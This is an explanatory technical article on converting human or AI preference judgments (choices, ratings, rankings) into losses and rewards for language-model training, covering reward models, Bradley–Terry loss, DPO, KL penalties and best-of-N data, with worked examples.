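# How preference judgments are turned into training signals for language models

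## What has to happen between a judgment and a weight update?

Preference training uses evaluations of a language model's answers to change the model. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, developers collect its answers to many prompts and show them to judges, who may be people or other AI models. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judges favour. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which played a large part in the success of ChatGPT.

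A judge returns a verdict such as "A is better than B" or "four out of five". To adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, a training algorithm needs either a loss that depends on those weights or a numerical reward for each response. The verdict must therefore be converted into a loss or a reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, calls this conversion "preference instantiation".

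### Why a verdict has no gradient

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from scores, a distribution over actions is called a policy. Preference training uses the same word for the model being trained. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the action is usually the whole response, so one prompt and one response make up a complete episode.

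The policy writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the response. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the product is extremely small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In the example, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. This sum is the log-probability of the response, and it appears in nearly every formula in this field.

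Training changes the weights by gradient descent. The developer defines a loss, a number that depends on the weights and falls as the model improves. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The algorithm moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. If a person has written a good answer for the model to imitate, the loss is easy to define, since it is the negative log-probability of that answer.

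Now try the same thing with "A is better than B". Nudge one weight by a hair. A and B are finished pieces of text, so the verdict on them stays exactly as it was, and the slope is zero for every weight in the model. Sampling fresh answers after the nudge does not help. The model picks whole tokens, so a fresh answer either stays the same or jumps to a different one, and a jump has no slope. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this discreteness as the reason developers usually turn to reinforcement learning. (Strictly, the average reward over all possible responses does vary smoothly with the weights. Nobody can add up all possible responses, so the algorithm has to estimate the slope from samples.)

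What does move smoothly is the probability that the policy gives to A, and the probability that it gives to B. A conversion has to attach the verdict to quantities like these. The simplest attachment is the policy-gradient update, which Lambert writes, in slightly different notation, as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for a response and π for the policy. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. Ψ is a number for how good y was. The update makes y more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude means a larger change. The verdict "A is better than B" suggests a positive Ψ for A and a negative Ψ for B, but not their sizes. Values of +1 and −1 would fit the verdict, and so would +0.3 and −2, so the method that converts verdicts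 into training signals has to set the sizes.

### What judges hand over

Judgments come in more forms than the simple choice:

- A choice picks the better of two answers.
- A graded choice adds how much better. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that accompanies his book, describes an 8-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models. It had no midpoint, so labelers had to take a side. Other scales have five points with a tie in the middle.
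- A rating gives one answer a score by itself, say from 1 to 5.
- A yes/no label is a thumbs up or down, or an answer to a question like "does this contain violent content?"
- A ranking puts several answers in order. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers yield 36.
- Rubric verdicts apply a list of explicit criteria, the rubric, to an answer and return a result for each criterion.

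A single project can collect several kinds of judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt. For evaluation, the labelers also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions about it.

Ratings and pairwise comparisons each lose information, and neither can be recovered from the other. Suppose a judge rates four answers to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, as 5, 4, 4 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The same judge then compares them two at a time. A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; C beats D. The ratings don't show that B beats C, and the comparisons don't show how bad D is, because C's win over D looks the same as B's win over C.

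The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in general terms. Choices and rankings show which answers people prefer, but not how strongly. Ratings show strength, but people use rating scales inconsistently, and some give mostly middle scores. The survey also analyzes HelpSteer3, a public dataset with choices, scores and written comments on the same answers. Choices alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregate preference, and scores and comments added only a little. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who collects only choices, but the test favored choices because its target was itself a preference.

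Much of the information about how strongly labelers prefer one answer over another never reaches training. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps the ratings separately. Even if a labeler marked one answer as far better on an 8-point scale, the usual loss receives the same label as it would for a near-tie.

### Three routes to an update

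Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT using the method that became standard. They gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts and used them to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. This fitting step has a usable gradient because the score depends smoothly on the reward model's weights. The policy then answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the policy toward higher scores. This stage needed no new human judgments because the reward model supplied the scores. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training also included imitation of human-written answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much converting preference judgments into a training signal contributed.

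Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and computes a loss directly from each comparison using the policy's own probabilities. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Training uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy does not have to generate any text.

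The remaining route keeps reinforcement learning but gets the reward directly from a judge during training, without a reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They prompted a language model to rate each new response from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. They wanted to avoid the problem of a reward model becoming stale, which happens because it learns from the starting policy's answers and the policy's later answers look less and less like those. On a summarization task, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct ratings 60% of the time over one whose reward model had learned from comparisons made by a judge of the same size. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from using ratings instead of comparisons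 or from judging fresh answers, because the policies differed in both ways.

Judges in this role don't have to give single ratings. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model that reasons before judging one answer, a pair or a whole list, depending on the task. The paper distinguishes these judges from the deterministic verifiers common in mathematics training, which check a response by a fixed rule and so leave hardly any judgment to convert.

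### The objective most routes share

Different as these procedures are, most of them aim at the same quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward r over many prompts x and the responses y that the policy generates. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, usually the frozen model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It equals the policy's log-probability of a response minus the reference policy's, averaged over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely generate. The coefficient β sets the penalty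 per unit of divergence.

The formula came from control theory, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ziegler and colleagues, in 2019, and later Korbak and colleagues with adopting it for language models. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If β is zero, only the reward counts, and nothing in the objective preserves what the policy could do before. DPO computes no separate reward, but its loss is derived from the same objective.

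The four answers illustrate the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B, C and D a 25% chance each, and the rewards are their ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 1. The best policy is what Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the "reward-tilted reference". Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to add up to one. The middle row shows the result for β = 1.

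| Policy | Chance of A, B, C, D | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Best policy | 57%, 21%, 21%, 1% | 4.54 | 0.36 | 4.18 |
| Always answer A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 5.00 | 1.39 | 3.61 |

Always giving the top-rated answer earns the most reward but scores lower overall once its divergence of 1.39 is penalized. B and C each end up with 21%, although the judge prefers B, because the ratings didn't record that preference and optimization can't recover it. Doubling all four ratings raises A's share from 57% to 79%, the same effect as halving β, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Having a judge score out of ten instead of five therefore changes the training run, unless a later step rescales the rewards.

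The KL penalty is less common in 2026 than it was a few years ago. Lambert reports that GLM-5 dropped it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its coefficient, β, to 0. Lambert attributes the decline to rewards that a program can verify, which are harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model's scores. That argument does not apply to rewards that come from judgments, where the original case for a penalty still stands.

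### Where the conversion sits in the pipeline

Song splits the work that comes before a policy update into three stages. Response synthesis determines whether the answers to be judged are old ones from a dataset or new ones from the current policy. Preference evaluation determines who judges them and in how much detail. Preference instantiation turns the results into a signal an optimizer can use, which can take three forms. A point-wise signal attaches a number or a yes/no label to one response. A pair-wise signal indicates that one response should become more likely relative to another. A group-wise signal covers a set of responses to the same prompt, for instance by scoring each one against the group's average.

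These labels describe what the policy receives, which may differ from what the judge gave. Song classifies InstructGPT-style training as point-wise because the policy receives one score per response, even though the reward model that produces the score was trained on comparisons. A developer could likewise convert the six comparisons among A, B, C and D into four scores, six pairs or one ranked list. The developer therefore has to choose the form of the signal as well as the form of the judgment.

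Song also advises that pair-wise and group-wise signals preserve the structure of preferences better than single scores do. This is plausible, and the four answers show one way it can be true, but the survey does not compare any methods experimentally. Song explains that a fair comparison is hard because results depend heavily on the model, data, scale and evaluation method.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with a judge applying a rubric to each answer. They kept the judge, rubric and learning algorithm the same and changed only the form of the verdict on each criterion, from true/false to a score from 0 to 10. Scores produced the better policy in 10 of 16 matched comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger of two judges, even though that judge was less accurate when it gave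 scores, measured against the majority vote of three larger models. The researchers think scores probably worked better because true/false verdicts gave many answers identical rewards, and a group of answers with identical rewards provides no training signal. The gains were small, at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the stronger judge, and some were within the spread of repeated runs.

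## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

The reward model behind InstructGPT gives each response a number, but labelers only indicated which responses they preferred. The usual method assumes that each response has a hidden score and that these scores determine how likely a labeler is to prefer one response over another. It then adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible.

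Nearly everyone turns a choice between two answers into a reward using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard framework for reward models with 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

### The probability model and its loss

Give each response to a prompt a positive strength u. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks A over B with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), so an answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers let it produce the logarithm of the strength, r = log u. Substituting this into the formula gives

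$$P(A \succ B \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.50, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(3) is 0.95. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

The probability of a whole dataset of choices is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

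$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that justifies treating an annotator's choice as a matter of chance. Each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator always picks the answer with the higher total. The chance comes from which annotator gets the pair. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is an older model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

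The loss depends only on how often annotators choose each answer. A trivial advantage that every annotator notices will therefore produce a larger reward margin than a big advantage that six in ten notice.

### How hard each comparison pushes

The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward model's weights φ is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} \;=\; -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

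A training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, with both changes weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice.

| Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training changes the network most on pairs that it ranks the wrong way round, and hardly at all on pairs that it already ranks confidently and correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this as a form of implicit hard-example mining.

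The weight never quite reaches zero, so when the verdicts are perfectly consistent, widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss, and no finite set of scores is best. The judge in the earlier example prefers A to B to C to D in all six comparisons. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give an average loss of 0.21, while scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0 give 0.07. In a real training run, the limits of the network, contradictory verdicts on similar pairs and the developer's decision to stop all restrict the margins, so the size of a margin partly reflects these factors.

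The gradient also has a second factor, the slope of the score difference, which causes a problem because it can make updates differ in size even when the margins are equal. A reward model typically turns a response into a long vector h and computes the score as r = w·h + b, where w and b are the weights of a final layer. For that layer, the update is proportional to h_c − h_r, the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. If two pairs have the same margin but the vectors in one are ten times as far apart, that pair gets ten times the update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the rest of the network follows a similar pattern. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, the gradients still grew steadily with distance.

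This is a problem because answers that are close together often differ in subtle ways. A working program and the same program with one fatal bug are close together, unlike a refusal and a harmful answer, so the loss only weakly corrects a mistake in ranking the two programs. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of any category. Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between its answers, measured relative to a running average. With base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs, this change raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in the best cases. The method assumes that one answer in a close pair is clearly better, and it amplifies noise if the answers are close because neither is better.

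### The missing zero point

Adding 10 to both scores in a pair doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the difference between them. The constant b in the final layer is also added to both scores, so it cancels and its gradient is always zero.

Judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, not just one constant overall. The loss stays the same if every answer to one prompt gains 10 points and every answer to another loses 3. Suppose a reward model scores two poems at 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question at −5 and −6. Scores of 2 and 1 for the tax answers would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore don't determine the seven-point gap between the better poem and the better tax answer, which comes from how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

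Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues set the overall constant by shifting the reward model's scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. This shift was the same for every prompt, so it didn't change the offsets between prompts. In theory, these offsets don't affect the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, because it rescales its probabilities within each prompt, which removes any constant. But training works from samples, and a large offset makes the updates noisier, which is one reason developers rescale rewards first.

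The scores have a meaningful unit, since doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities. The margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, is the logarithm of the odds that a judge makes the recorded choice. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean each labeler picked the more popular answer with probability 0.84, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.6.

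### From tournaments to language models

Bradley and Terry's model suited problems such as ranking sports teams from their match results, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the model to deep reinforcement learning. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the system learned most of the tasks with between 15 minutes and five hours of their time.

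Under Bradley–Terry, a judge's chance of error shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from σ(Δ) to 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ). With this change, a single misclick on an easy pair has much less influence on training. At a margin of −5, where the person's choice strongly contradicts the scores, the ordinary loss gives the pair a weight of 0.99, and the modified loss gives it 0.11.

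InstructGPT used the plain loss but collected rankings, which are a quick way to gather comparisons, and split each one into all its pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, since each answer in a ranking of nine, for example, could appear in eight separate updates. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch element, so the reward model had to process each answer only once, and divided the summed loss by the number of pairs. Lambert points out that this division also stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

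Preference datasets for language models have far fewer comparisons per competitor than tournaments do. Sun and colleagues compare reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Arena had 130 models and 1.7 million votes, an average of more than 26,000 matches per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared only once, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. A reward model can work anyway because it computes the score from the text, so a verdict on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated score differences approach the true ones as data accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly and judges choose as the model assumes.

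### What the loss learns when the model is false

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, imagine an annotator who has a probability distribution over answers and picks between any two in proportion to their probabilities. Such an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, and with enough varied comparisons, the learned reward is the logarithm of the annotator's distribution plus a constant. They also show that if the annotator behaves differently, the same procedure can produce a badly tuned policy.

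Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the assumption and start from the dataset. For a given prompt, write n(a, b) for how often the data contain answer a as the winner and answer b as the loser. The data then determine, for each pair, the share of comparisons that a wins:

$$\text{share won by } a \text{ against } b \;=\; \frac{n(a,b)}{n(a,b) + n(b,a)}$$

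They call this the conditional preference distribution. It exists even if the answers have no hidden scores, but the Bradley–Terry model can represent it only if one score per answer can reproduce all the shares. Suppose many judges compare three answers, E, F and G, and E beats F, F beats G, and E beats G, each 73% of the time. The first two results each require a score difference of 1. The difference between E and G must then be 2, which would mean E beats G 88% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three results.

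The loss settles on a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, it equals the average KL divergence between the observed shares and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the closest preference distribution that the Bradley–Terry family contains, a KL projection. For the three answers, the projection depends on the mix of pairs:

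| Comparison | Observed | Fit with all pairs equally common | Fit with E–G pairs ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| E beats F | 73% | 66% | 63% |
| F beats G | 73% | 66% | 63% |
| E beats G | 73% | 80% | 74% |

The judges behave identically in both fits, but changing only how pairs are sampled reduces the margin between E and F from 0.68 to 0.53.

To check the theorem, Pukdee and colleagues built two synthetic sets of preferences with the same projection, only one of which fits the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the same target in both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that fits the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other set, where more data cannot remove the remaining error.

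They also give a condition under which the model is guaranteed to hold. If, for each prompt, the winners come from one distribution p₊ and the losers come independently from another distribution p₋, then the preferences have the Bradley–Terry form, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. An answer that makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers gets a reward of log 3, or 1.1. An answer equally common on both sides gets 0.

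Developers can satisfy this condition by design, for instance by having a strong model write every chosen answer and a weak model write every rejected one, with no judge comparing them. The Bradley–Terry model will then fit the data very well, but the reward will measure whatever distinguishes the strong model's answers from the weak model's, including length and formatting. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the reward tracks quality.

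The condition fails when someone creates the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two then depend on each other. Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong violation as a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a bad fit, since dependent pairs can still produce shares that the model represents exactly. They concede that testing the condition on real text may be difficult.

### Does a reward need more than the right order?

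Sun and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry loss is stricter than necessary, because it trains a reward model to match the probability of each choice when the model's purpose is to identify the better answer. They argue that a learned reward is good enough if it puts answers in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property.

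This opens the way to a simpler method. Break up each pair, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the single response. The classifier's raw output before the logistic function, its logit, serves as the reward. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c)\big) \;-\; \log\big(1 - \sigma(s(x,y_r))\big)$$

where s is the logit. The classifier never computes a difference between two scores, so its zero has a meaning: an answer with a logit of 0 is as likely to have won its comparison as to have lost it. A mediocre answer that happened to face a terrible one still gets the label 1, which looks like a serious flaw. But the ideal classifier's logit is log p₊/p₋, exactly the reward that the Bradley–Terry loss recovers when winners and losers are independent. In that case the two methods have the same target and differ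 only in how they approach it from limited data.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with noise added so that between 5% and 38% of them were wrong. The trained models were then used to pick the best of 500 answers, and the improvement was measured with the existing reward model's noise-free scores. Classifiers generally did better, and their results declined less as more labels were wrong, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

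The classifiers performed better in these runs even though the Bradley–Terry assumption was true, since the noise followed the logistic formula. Their advantage must therefore come from how they learn from finite, noisy data. It is less clear how far this advantage carries over to practice, because the reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed text embeddings, whereas developers usually train a whole language model.

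The argument about order also fits the test better than it fits reinforcement learning, because picking the best of 500 answers uses only the order of the rewards, while a policy trained under the KL-penalised objective also uses their sizes. For example, if the reference policy assigns equal probability to three answers and β = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 67% under the best policy. Rewards of 4, 1 and 0 keep the same order but raise that probability to 94%.

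Neither loss requires the two answers to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues tried comparing answers to different prompts. These comparisons relate the scores of answers to different prompts, which same-prompt pairs cannot do. The two answers also tend to differ more in quality, so annotators mislabel fewer pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs were better, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. However, the experiments used a simulated annotator that could score any answer to any prompt. A person may find it much harder to judge whether a poem is better than an answer about taxes.

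### The choice of pairs shapes the reward

If the reward depends on how winners and losers are distributed, then whoever assembles the pairs partly designs the reward. In a popular method called best-of-N, a judge picks the best of N answers sampled from a model, and that answer is paired with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns from such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*.

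They start with a simplified version in which the judge never errs and the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the same model. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y, in other words its percentile. An answer y comes out best if all N samples are at or below its level and at least one of them is y. If y has a small probability p, the chance of this is about N·p·F(y)^(N−1). Dividing by p, the chance that y appears as the rejected answer, and taking the logarithm gives

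$$r(y) \;\approx\; (N-1)\,\log F(y) + \log N$$

The log N is the same for every answer and drops out. What remains is the logarithm of the percentile, stretched by N − 1:

| N | Margin, 50th over 10th percentile | Margin, 90th over 50th | Margin, 99th over 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.83 | 1.76 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 24.1 | 8.82 | 1.43 |

With the same judge and the same answers, the margin between the 90th and the 50th percentile is 0.59 if the developer sampled two candidates and 1.76 if the developer sampled four. The order is always correct, but the sizes of the margins come from ranks within the model's own output, so how strongly the judge preferred the better answer does not affect them. The reward also separates bad answers from middling ones far more than it separates good answers from the best.

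In practice, developers take the rejected answer from the same N candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. The better answer then wins every time, and the margins can grow without limit, as they did for the perfectly consistent judge. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the network's scores have fixed bounds, the learned margins approach those of the corresponding independent version as N grows. The two versions' margins differ most when N is small, so the figure of 0.59 does not apply to ordinary two-answer comparisons, where both answers come from the same draw.

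Wide margins are useful because a network can misjudge them by a fair amount and still get the order right. But when N is large, nearly all the comparisons involve the very best answers, so the data contain little about how the middling ones compare with one another. Connectivity measures how well the training data can distinguish two candidate reward functions that disagree about the pairs that matter at test time. It is the ratio of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the test pairs, in the worst case, so a value near zero means that some large error would barely show up in training. As N increases, margins grow in proportion to it, while the guaranteed minimum for connectivity shrinks exponentially.

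In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues measured both quantities on real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every model on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
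| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but still beat the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback did best, but it had the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets that differ in so many ways can't separate the two influences.

The best-of-N experiments are a cleaner test. On synthetic data, a large N gave the most accurate reward model when there were few pairs, and a small N did when there were many. With about 131,000 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a strong existing reward model as the judge, a larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. With more pairs, a smaller N matched its accuracy but never exceeded it.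 On these prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when judgments are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. The first half of that advice depends on how much work each judgment takes. The N = 16 data used 32,768 generated answers, twice as many as the N = 2 data, but a quarter as many pairs. This is a good trade if a judge can spot the best of 16 at a glance, as may be possible with images. Finding the winner by knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers, not log₂N as the paper suggests, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs would therefore need 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the N = 2 data. For a judge who compares long texts two at a time, N = 2 takes much less work.

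The developer can also change which answers enter the pool. Since the reward depends on percentiles, the margin between two answers grows when more of the model's answers fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 and only 512 pairs per dataset, by sampling more or fewer answers from a chosen band of scores. On safety prompts, where it matters most to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring answers improved the reward model and adding high-scoring ones made it substantially worse, as predicted. On grade-school mathematics, the theory favours including many nearly correct solutions, but accuracy rose when the researchers removed answers from the middle of the range. Their explanation is that the model was already so strong at these problems that its middling answers scored about as high as the correct answers in the test set, so the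 useful contrasts were among lower-scoring answers.

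## How does a rating of a single answer become a training target?

A rating is already a number, so a reward model can learn to predict it directly. The rating scale also sets a common zero point, which comparisons leave undetermined. But raters use the scale differently, and the reward model learns their habits along with their judgments.

### Predicting the number

The network can be the same as in a Bradley–Terry reward model, with a linear layer that turns the internal vector for the response's last token into a score. Only the loss changes. For a response y with rating s, it is the squared error:

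$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

The gradient of the squared error is 2(r − s) times the slope of the score, so it is proportional to the error and is zero when the prediction matches the rating. With the Bradley–Terry loss and consistent verdicts, widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss. With squared error, the best scores are finite, and for the four answers rated 5, 4, 4 and 1 they are equal to the ratings. If several people rate the same answer, the squared error is smallest at their average, so ratings of 5, 5 and 2 give the same target as three ratings of 4.

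Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained models of this kind at NVIDIA. Annotators rated 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the linear layer output one number for each attribute. The researchers argue that a separate verbosity score helps the network avoid mistaking length for quality, but a later test gives this little support. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes. The five scores also have to be combined into one before reinforcement learning can use them.

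The quality of the ratings made a much bigger difference. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which had the same five attributes. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response, compared with one for HelpSteer, but its responses were also more varied.

### When the steps of the scale are unequal

Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Raters may not see it that way, since a 4 might cover everything from decent to very good while a 5 is reserved for the exceptional. Ordinal regression is an older statistical method that uses only the order of the ratings. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe the standard version. Each answer has a hidden score r, and learned thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … divide the line of possible scores into one interval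 per rating. The probability of a rating of k or lower is

$$P(s \le k) \;=\; \sigma\big(\zeta_k - r\big)$$

and the probability of exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. Training maximises the probability of the observed ratings, adjusting the network and the thresholds together. Suppose the thresholds on a five-point scale turn out to be −3, −2, 0 and 3, so that a 4 covers a wide range:

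| Hidden score | Rated 3 or lower | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 12% | 3.78 |
| 2 | 12% | 61% | 27% | 4.13 |
| 5 | 1% | 11% | 88% | 4.87 |
| 6 | <1% | 4% | 95% | 4.95 |

The hidden score rises by one point from the first row to the second, and again from the third to the fourth. The average rating rises by 0.34 in the first case but only 0.08 in the second, where most ratings are already at the top of the scale. A squared-error model learns the average rating, so it adds little reward when a policy improves answers that are already good. An ordinal model can use the hidden score as the reward instead, but its equal steps depend on the assumption that raters' errors follow the logistic curve and are equally large for all answers.

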